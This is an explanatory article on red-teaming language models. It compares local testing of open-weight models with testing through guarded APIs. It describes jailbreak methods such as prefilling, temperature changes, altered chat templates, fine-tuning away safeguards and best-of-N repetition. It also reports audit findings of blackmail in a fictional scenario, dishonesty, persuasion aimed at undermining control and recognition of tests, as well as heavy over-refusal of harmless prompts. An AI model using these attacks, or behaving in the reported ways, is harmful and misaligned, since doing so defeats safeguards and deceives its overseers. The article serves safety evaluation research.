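# Red-teaming open-weight models locally and testing guarded APIs: why the results differ

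## Open weights, guarded services and the purpose of a red team

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it to find its faults before someone who wants to exploit them does. Testers can send requests to a model on its developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, or they can download the model and run it on their own machine. The same model often gives different results in the two settings. This matters most when a developer is deciding whether to let the public download a model it has tested mainly as an online service.

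### What the weights are

A language model generates text through a very long calculation. Software turns the prompt into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to get a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the calculation does at each step. Training sets them by making small adjustments over a great many examples. The weights contain the model's facts and skills, as well as its tendency to decline some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the whole model.

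An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It is not necessarily open source, which usually also requires the training code and data and a permissive licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Their weights are public, but the licence is restrictive and Meta does not release the training code. The report describes access as a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and APIs, to downloadable weights, and then to weights, data and code together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or switch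 it off.

### The path of a request

A guarded API adds provider-side safeguards, which are controls that act outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's most capable model to date, describes a full set of them.

In most products, the service puts a system prompt before the user's prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in tests on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic had seen the same improvement with the earlier Claude Opus 5, compared with using the API without a system prompt.

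OpenAI's filters scan both the user's messages and the model's replies. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a second, specially trained monitor identifies the reply's threat category and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers track the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks it. The model may also refuse by itself, independently of these filters.

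The exchange can also affect the tester's account later. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then tighten the blocking, restrict access or ban the account. It applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it rates as higher risk and looser restrictions to vetted researchers. Two testers who send the same words can therefore get different answers. The answer may also come from a model other than the one under test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 diverted tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 on part of one independent benchmark.

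Nearly all of this is absent when testers run the model on their own machines. The tester loads the weights into a program that runs them, types a prompt and reads the answer. The tester can write any system prompt or use none, and chooses the sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The developer receives no log. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the filter is a separate program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

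### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards on the server

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that the developer built into its weights. The two main kinds are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and training-data filtering, which prevents it from learning certain dangerous material. Input and output filters, monitoring, rate limits, identity checks and account bans stay on the server.

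The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same division in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but AISI adds that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

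Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker needs to change only its behaviour. However, a user can still supply the information that filtering removed, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool.

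Safeguards on the server can change what a user receives even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations. The weights therefore cannot explain a difference in test results between the two. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version for testing. In general, a helpful-only model never had refusal training or has had its refusals removed, so the difference is in its weights.

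### What a red team measures

Much red-teaming consists of looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. What counts as a fair attack depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker and their goals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides the threat model into three parts: the criteria for success, the range of harmful goals the test should cover, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

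The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. In a slightly simplified form of their notation, a system L gives the response L(P; φ) to a prompt P, where φ stands for the configuration, including the system prompt and the sampling settings. A judge J, which may be a person or another model, marks each response 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over n attacks:

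attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ))

Every term in this expression can change the result. When a tester uses a guarded API, L is the model together with its filters, and the provider sets at least part of φ. When the tester runs the model locally, L is the model alone, and the tester sets all of φ.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A model may also agree to help and then give a useless answer, which is neither a refusal nor, for a strict judge, a successful attack, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. A high refusal rate is desirable only when the requests are harmful. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

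Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable. In their medical example, a trial can't show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. Their formal setup leaves out attacks that rely on access to the weights, but the argument applies to those attacks too. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on a guarded API and 60% of the time on a local copy of the same model. Both figures are correct, but they describe different systems under different conditions, so the 5% figure is not an estimate of how often attacks will succeed once the weights are public.

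A red team also needs to describe the attacker, which Zhang finds developers often leave implicit. He proposes that they state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own. With open weights, these tiers overlap because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download without special skill. A test that models only ordinary users with the original file will miss this route.

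### Three questions a test may ask

A red team may want to know whether the product misbehaves, whether an attacker can beat its safeguards, or what the model could do without safeguards. Each question requires a different setup, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra contains examples of all three.

SecureBio tested refusals in the product, with the model and its safeguards working together. To find out whether an attacker could beat those safeguards, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a testing API that showed which stage of the defences had blocked an attempt. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. OpenAI also attacked the model without the production filters, which measures only the strength of the refusal training. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor,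 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports this result.

Capability tests need the safeguards removed, because a refusal looks like a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. OpenAI used a helpful-only version for the most sensitive biological tasks, and SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers switched off.

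Which of these questions matters depends on the developer's plans for the model. Tse and colleagues hold that a developer can assess a closed model as deployed, with its system prompt, refusal training and monitoring in place. They say it should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. This seems right, though it is much more demanding for the tester, and no single test covers everything such an actor might try. Zhang cites the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

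### What changes when the tester holds the weights

Testing a model locally can give different results from testing it through a guarded API, partly because there is no provider-side filtering, so the tester is testing only the model.

Someone testing an open-weight model can write prompts and can also tamper with the model by altering its weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning, the best-known method of tampering, is also common outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

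An attacker running a model locally can also make as many attempts as time and computing power allow. On a guarded service, each failed attack leaves a trace, and an attacker can lose the account after a run of them. Repeating a request can be enough by itself to get past a refusal. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of the cybersecurity tasks in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

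Release is also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. Such sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on other people's machines keep working, and the developer cannot make users install a corrected version. A provider can patch its own service the same day it learns of a new jailbreak, whereas a test before an open-weight release has to allow for attacks that nobody has yet invented.

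### Cases in between

Two common arrangements fall between the guarded API and the private machine.

| Arrangement | Who controls the filters | Can the tester change the weights? | Who can stop further attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded API | The developer | No | The developer |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The developer | Yes, by submitting training examples | The developer |
| Open weights on a third party's servers | The host | Only if the host allows it, or after downloading them | The host, on its own service |
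| Open weights on the tester's machine | The tester | Yes | Nobody |

When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the host decides which filters to add, if any. A test through that host measures the host's version of the service, and an attacker who finds it too strict can switch hosts or download the weights. It therefore helps to know how the model was accessed when interpreting a published result. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services and found that safeguards posed little obstacle. This finding provides little evidence about the safeguards a user of DeepSeek's own API would encounter.

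Fine-tuning through an API lets customers retrain a closed model without receiving its weights, which exposes it to some of the same tampering as an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training this way, and adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The provider of a closed model still hosts the altered version, so it can filter the output, inspect the training examples and close the account. Inspection can miss harmful examples that a customer has disguised as innocent ones, and Casper and colleagues list detecting them reliably as an open problem.

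## How provider-side filtering changes test results

A harmful answer reaches the user of a guarded API only if it gets past every stage on the way. The chance of that is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(request passes the input filter) × P(model complies, once it has seen the request) × P(answer passes the output filter, once the model has complied)

In a hypothetical test, a model with no filters would answer 20 of 100 harmful requests. The API's input filter blocks 60 of the requests, including 12 of those 20. The other 40 reach the model, which answers 8. The output filter blocks 6 of these answers, so the user receives 2. The attack success rate through the API is therefore 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2%. A test on a local copy of the model would give 20%, because it would include the 18 answers that the filters prevented.

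A tester can't work back from the 2% to the 20% without knowing what the filters did. The same 2% could come from a model that answers all 100 requests behind filters that stop 98 of them, or from a model that answers 2 requests with no filters at all. Publishing the weights would be far riskier for the first model. Even a tester who isolates the middle factor, the model's compliance rate on the requests that reach it, can misread it, because filters do not block at random. If the input filter removes the most blatant requests, which the model would have refused anyway, the model looks more compliant on the remainder than it is overall.

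### Attributing a refusal to the model or the filter

Many published refusal rates combine blocks by the provider with refusals by the model itself. For example, OpenAI explains that SecureBio's figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a benchmark, BioTIER, that counts outright blocks together with replies that a jury of models judged not to answer the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same benchmark and counts both provider blocks and successful calls that return no text as refusals. This is a sensible way to score a product, but it doesn't separately measure how often the weights alone produce a refusal.

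In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) sorted AI agents' test runs into provider blocks, refusals by the model and genuine attempts. They gave the agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, and ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software. In most combinations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused 4%.

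A local copy of the model would not show the same 4% refusal rate, because the API model never saw the tasks that the filter had blocked. It refused roughly one in fifteen of the tasks that reached it. The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. In one GPT-5.5 combination, the filter again blocked 40% of the routine tasks, but the model now rejected another 20%. The change of wording seems to have affected the model's decisions but barely changed the filter's.

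This kind of sorting depends on the provider marking its blocks. Wintermute and colleagues identified blocks by a fixed message in replies from OpenAI and xAI and by a status code from Anthropic. They list no marker for Google, the other provider they tested. About a tenth of their 5,136 runs left no usable output, and they counted these as not blocked. The Beam report's rule, however, counts an empty reply as a refusal. A service that returns mostly empty replies could therefore appear to refuse almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the scoring rule.

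Without markers, a tester has to infer the cause from the pattern of replies. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models through APIs, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% received the same reason label, which the researchers read as a sign of a policy filter using a few standard replies. They conclude that their figures describe each provider's access path (the model and whatever surrounds it) and should not be read as measurements of the weights. That conclusion is sound, but the evidence for a filter is indirect because refusal training can also produce uniform replies.

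In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% of prompts about harmless human proteins. They describe this as blanket refusal by the model, but a later test of Kimi K2.6's successor suggests that a filter may have been responsible.

### The Anzen Research audit of Kimi K3

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. British and American government evaluators had tested its ability to carry out a simulated cyberattack (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), but not its honesty or its refusals. Two weeks after the release, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published for Anzen Research, compared two ways of accessing the model.

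One was Moonshot's own endpoint, which Agarwal reached through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosting companies. Moonshot's filter was on, and so was the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. The other was a copy of the official weights hosted by a different company, Together, with no filter and reasoning turned off.

| Test | Moonshot's endpoint (filter, reasoning on) | Official weights at Together (no filter, reasoning off) |
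|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade, "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade, plainly harmful aims | 0% | 58% |

The refusal figures come from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. Moonshot's endpoint returned empty completions (replies with no text) for most of the harmless prompts and for 93.1% of the questions in WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Agarwal concludes that the 70% refusal rate reflects Moonshot's filter and that the weights are well calibrated. If so, the filter raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 11.5 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 66.

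The blackmail test puts the model in a story where it could blackmail someone. The two figures for the unfiltered setup come from grading the same runs in two ways. The unfiltered weights produced no harmful behaviour in parallel scenarios about leaking information and causing a death. The honesty test, MASK, checks whether the model stays truthful when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. Kimi K3 came first of four models on MASK when Agarwal used Moonshot's endpoint, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.85. When he used the unfiltered weights, it came third, just behind GPT-4o at 0.54.

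Filtering alone cannot explain these gaps, because the setups also differed in whether the model reasoned, which host ran it, and which default sampling settings that host used. Errors in number format or prompt formatting can also make two copies of a model behave differently. To isolate the filter, Agarwal would have needed to run the unfiltered weights with reasoning on, or Moonshot's endpoint with reasoning off. He acknowledges part of the problem, calling the filtered results a lower bound on misbehaviour and warning that neither setup shows the worst the model could do.

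The evidence for a filter is strongest for the harmless prompts, where a large share of replies were blank. It isn't conclusive, because a reasoning model can also return nothing if it reaches its output limit before starting the answer. For the blackmail test, the evidence points more towards the model's reasoning. In what appear to be the 100 filtered runs, Agarwal found that the model's written reasoning identified the scenario as a test every time, so the filter had not blocked the prompts. It could still have removed some final answers. Agarwal doesn't report how many replies were empty in the blackmail, honesty or persuasion tests, which would help to determine whether a filter affected those results.

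The audit is one person's work, and its parts do not always agree:

- The appendix describes the 22–26% blackmail range as the spread between the two setups, but in the main text both figures belong to the unfiltered one.
- The appendix entry for XSTest gives 44.177 for unsafe prompts and 98.000 for safe ones, which matches neither setup in the text.
- Agarwal attributes the blackmail and honesty gaps to reasoning in the discussion, and to reasoning and filtering together in the methods.
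- He states that all logs are public, then notes that the item-by-item logs for Kimi K3's knowledge tests are missing.

The audit's limitations section has a heading but no text, and Moonshot had not replied by publication. The difference between 70% and 4% on harmless prompts is still too large to be chance. The audit is good evidence that Kimi K3's results depend heavily on how a tester accesses the model, but much weaker evidence of how much the filter changes the model's apparent honesty or willingness to persuade.

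### When blocked answers count as wrong

Filters hide cases where a model complies with harmful requests, so the model looks safer than it would if tested without them. They can also hide what the model knows. This makes the model look safer in tests of dangerous capabilities too, but in ordinary benchmarks it makes the product look less capable than the underlying model.

In Agarwal's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested through Anthropic's API for comparison, scored 26.4% on WMDP-bio, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. The provider's filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and each block counted as a wrong answer. On the 516 questions that got through, the model scored 65.1%. Agarwal's confidence interval for that score, 62.4% to 67.7%, is too narrow because its width matches a sample of all 1,273 questions. For 516 questions, the interval is roughly 61%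 to 69%.

The 65.1% is not a reliable estimate for the whole test either, because the blocked questions may be harder than the rest, or they may be the ones the model is best at answering. Counting every block as a correct answer would give 85.9%, so the score for the whole test could fall anywhere in a range of almost 60 percentage points.

Evaluators handle the missing answers differently. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its accuracy scores. OpenAI reports the raw score and an upper bound that counts refusals as successes. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra's raw score was 63.33% and its upper bound was 90.00%. The experts' score, which OpenAI uses as a warning threshold, was 80%, so the model crossed it only when refusals counted as successes. OpenAI attributes the refusals mainly to safety training, so this scoring problem arises with or without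 a filter.

When a filter blocked a question sent to Claude Fable 5 through the API, a tester could accept an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 or record a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published both versions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with the substitute answers and 55.56% with blocks counted as failures. Counting blocks as failures moved the model from second place to 94th. The first score includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second includes questions Fable 5 never saw, so neither measures Fable 5 alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the substitution happened automatically and appeared only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who saved just the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

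### The measured benefit of classifiers

The best direct measurements of what a filter adds come from Anthropic, which can test the same model with its filters on and off. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A test through the API would therefore have found attacks succeeding about one-twentieth as often as a test of the weights.

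*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this protection raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four successive designs on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for attacks and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

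| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system first runs a low-compute check on the model's internal activations, then sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that works on all eight questions. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system alongside a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and puts the system's compute use at about 1% of the model's.

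These are strong results, but the ranking of the designs is less certain than the table suggests. The rate for the production system is based on a single discovery. If that system were no better than the previous generation, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The target questions, payments and guarded models also changed between some of the trials. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

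Anthropic also reports that the production system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, 0.05% compared with 0.38% in 2025. The reduction is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, which refused 0.073%.

Filters also make the attacks that get through less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks of the kind that had defeated an earlier filter affected Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone running a model locally has no provider's filter to evade and so avoids this loss. An attack success rate measured through an API can therefore understate the difference between local and API testing, unless the grader also checks how good the harmful answers are.

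### Revoked accounts, changing filters and hidden prompts

Testers can repeat a local test with the same model file years later, but repeating a test through an API depends on the provider continuing to offer the same service. This is a particular problem for safety testers because their requests resemble misuse.

During the Kimi K3 audit, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use. He had been using OpenAI models both as a comparison and to grade other models' answers, so he had sent them many questions about dangerous biology. He searched the logs and found no refused or shortened replies that he could attribute to OpenAI flagging his use, so the revocation probably did not distort the results he already had. However, he could no longer use that key to repeat or extend the work. An evaluator testing one company's model can therefore lose access to another's.

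Enforcement short of a ban could distort the data more than a ban would. OpenAI can tighten its safeguards for a suspicious account, so a long red-teaming run could begin under one set of safeguards and end under another. If the tester does not notice, the average result will not be accurate for either set.

Providers also change filters without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting that many legitimate users would have requests diverted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it planned to reduce these false alarms through later updates. A biology test run in the first week would mostly have measured the launch filter, and the same test run after an update could give a very different score even if the weights were identical.

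Filtering is harder to detect when the provider secretly weakens an answer, because the result looks like a genuine attempt. A tester who only sorts replies into blocks and refusals would miss it. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, Anthropic initially weakened some of Fable 5's answers this way by altering prompts and redirecting the model internally. After complaints, it replaced this with an open warning and a switch to Opus 4.8. BestHub is a secondary source, but the change log in the model's system card offers some support. In it, Anthropic says its safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models are "no longer different in nature" from the others.

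Testers also cannot tell from a new version number what changed. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Claude Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, so the increase brought no gain there. The new version could have had different weights, a stricter filter or both, and the test could not show which. The same uncertainty affects published comparisons when a provider retests its older models. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched.

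Hidden system prompts also make results vary. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 questions. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. The researchers consider the stability of Anthropic's models consistent with a filter outside the model, which a change of system prompt would affect less. The sample is small, but shifts this large mean that instructions a host adds, and that the tester cannot see, could account for much of the difference between two published refusal rates.

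## Control over prompts and sampling, and unlimited attempts

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can get it to answer a request it refused without changing its weights. Control over the input text and sampling settings can be enough, and so can trying again.

### What a local tester controls

Refusal training makes a refusal the most likely reply to a harmful request in the kinds of conversation the training covered. A tester can change the outcome by using a kind of conversation it did not cover, or by changing how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities.

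The system prompt is the most familiar control. A local tester can leave out safety instructions that the developer relied on, or write instructions that make refusal less likely. Weidener and colleagues found that changing the system prompt can greatly shift some models' refusal rates.

A language model reads one continuous run of text, so the software uses a chat template to add markers that show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. The model learned to refuse in text with this layout. With another layout, a refusal is less probable, and the model may continue the request as if it were an unfinished document. A provider normally applies the template itself and puts the customer's text only in the user's turn.

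The main sampling setting is temperature. The model gives every possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance. At temperature 1, the refusal has a probability of 99% and the compliant opening 1%. At temperature 2, the compliant opening rises to about 9%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 0.01%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the model refuses every time. A real model chooses among many thousands of words, but temperature affects their probabilities in the same way.

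### Prefilling the reply

A local tester can also write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Normally the model samples its first word from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If the tester fixes the first k words, the model instead samples word k+1 from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₖ). When those k words express agreement, a refusal would have to contradict what the reply already says. Prefilling works well because refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

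In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on 50 open-weight models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. They wrote five versions of each opening for every request, and counted a success only when two automated judges both rated the answer substantially helpful. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without prefilling, to match the number of prefilled attempts.

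Without prefilling, most of the recent large models resisted harmful requests fairly well, although DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. With prefilling, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for most of the others. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds would have succeeded on nearly every request with almost every model, and on 75% with the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant to prefilling than smaller ones.

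On average across six models, an opening that expressed generic agreement worked on 19.6% of requests, while the best kind of opening worked on 73.7%. A model's resistance to one stock phrase is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

Several reasoning models produced the harmful material in their written reasoning, but often gave a refusal as the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which is right for a local user, who can read everything the model writes. A service that hides the reasoning would have shown only the refusal.

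Some providers' APIs also allow prefilling, but their filters can still scan the result. A developer can train a model to resist prefilling. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to refuse even when its response begins with one of 86 openings that agree to the request. The training picks an opening at random for each harmful prompt at every step. The paper then tests the defence on openings that the training did not include.

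### The chance of one success in N attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.001, or one success per thousand attempts on average, a tester whose account is banned after 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing a success. Someone who makes 5,000 attempts on a local copy has a chance of more than 99%. These chances differ only because of the number of attempts, since the model is equally likely to refuse each attempt in both cases.

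The formula also shows that a short run without a success proves little. Fifty failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 6% per attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. Attacks on some models, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro in AISI's tests, succeed in far fewer attempts.

Repeated attempts count only if they differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that 100 attempts with one of their attacks amounted to a single attempt, because the attack produced the same prompt every time and they were running the model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They repeated the whole experiment at temperature 1. They recommend routinely counting the distinct replies, while allowing for filters that return the same refusal message each time.

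### Why success over many prompts can follow a power law

The formula assumes a single value of p, but some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. For m prompts with their own probabilities pᵢ, the average success rate after N attempts at each is:

average success = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Putting the average p into the simple formula overestimates the success rate when p varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.1 and the other half p = 0.0001. With the average of about 0.05, the formula predicts 99% success after 100 attempts per prompt. The true figure is about 50%, because nearly all the easy prompts but only about 1% of the hard ones have succeeded. After 10,000 attempts per prompt, it is still about 82%.

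The average success rate per attempt can even mislead about which defence is better. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful tasks. SAGE, which makes the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. But attacks succeeded at least once on 12 tasks with SAGE and on only 10 with the classifier, because the classifier's roughly 440 failures were concentrated on fewer tasks than SAGE's roughly 20.

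*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) brought attention to the effect of repetition. The method makes random changes to a prompt, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and resends it until one version works. Across many models, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When success is already common, the left side is close to the share of prompts on which every attempt has failed. With b = 0.4, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 60% of the remaining failures. This is much slower than for a single prompt with p = 0.01, where the chance that every attempt fails falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000.

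In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference. They confirmed on 159 harmful prompts that, for each prompt, the chance of every attempt failing falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N, as the simple formula predicts. As N grows, however, the easy prompts succeed and the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones. They proved that the average across prompts follows a power law with exponent b when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), which means that enough prompts have a tiny but nonzero chance of success. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Its success rate rose faster than a power law because every prompt succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the rise.

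This makes it possible to forecast a long attack from a short one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate after 1,000, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each prompt's observed success rate into the simple formula gave a mean error of 12.04 points, largely because the formula gives a prompt with no success in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes were less successful than a trained attack generator at first, but more successful by the 15th attempt.

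*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the exponent rises slowly with N, so a power law fitted to a short test would underestimate what a very long attack achieves. Biroli fitted the model on up to 100 variations of each prompt, predicted the results of 10,000, and checked the predictions against a separate run of that length. The evidence comes from five language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of it comes from adding noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which requires a local copy. The dispute affects forecasts for very large N, but both approaches support using a moderate number of attempts to estimate the effect of many more, provided the attack, the language model and the judge stay the same.

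### When extra attempts help less

The formula counts a success even if the attacker doesn't recognize it. Suppose an attacker makes 5,000 attempts with p = 0.001 and uses an automated judge that wrongly approves 1% of bad answers. The judge passes about 5 good answers and 50 bad ones. An expert could tell them apart, but an attacker who needs the model because they lack expertise may not be able to.

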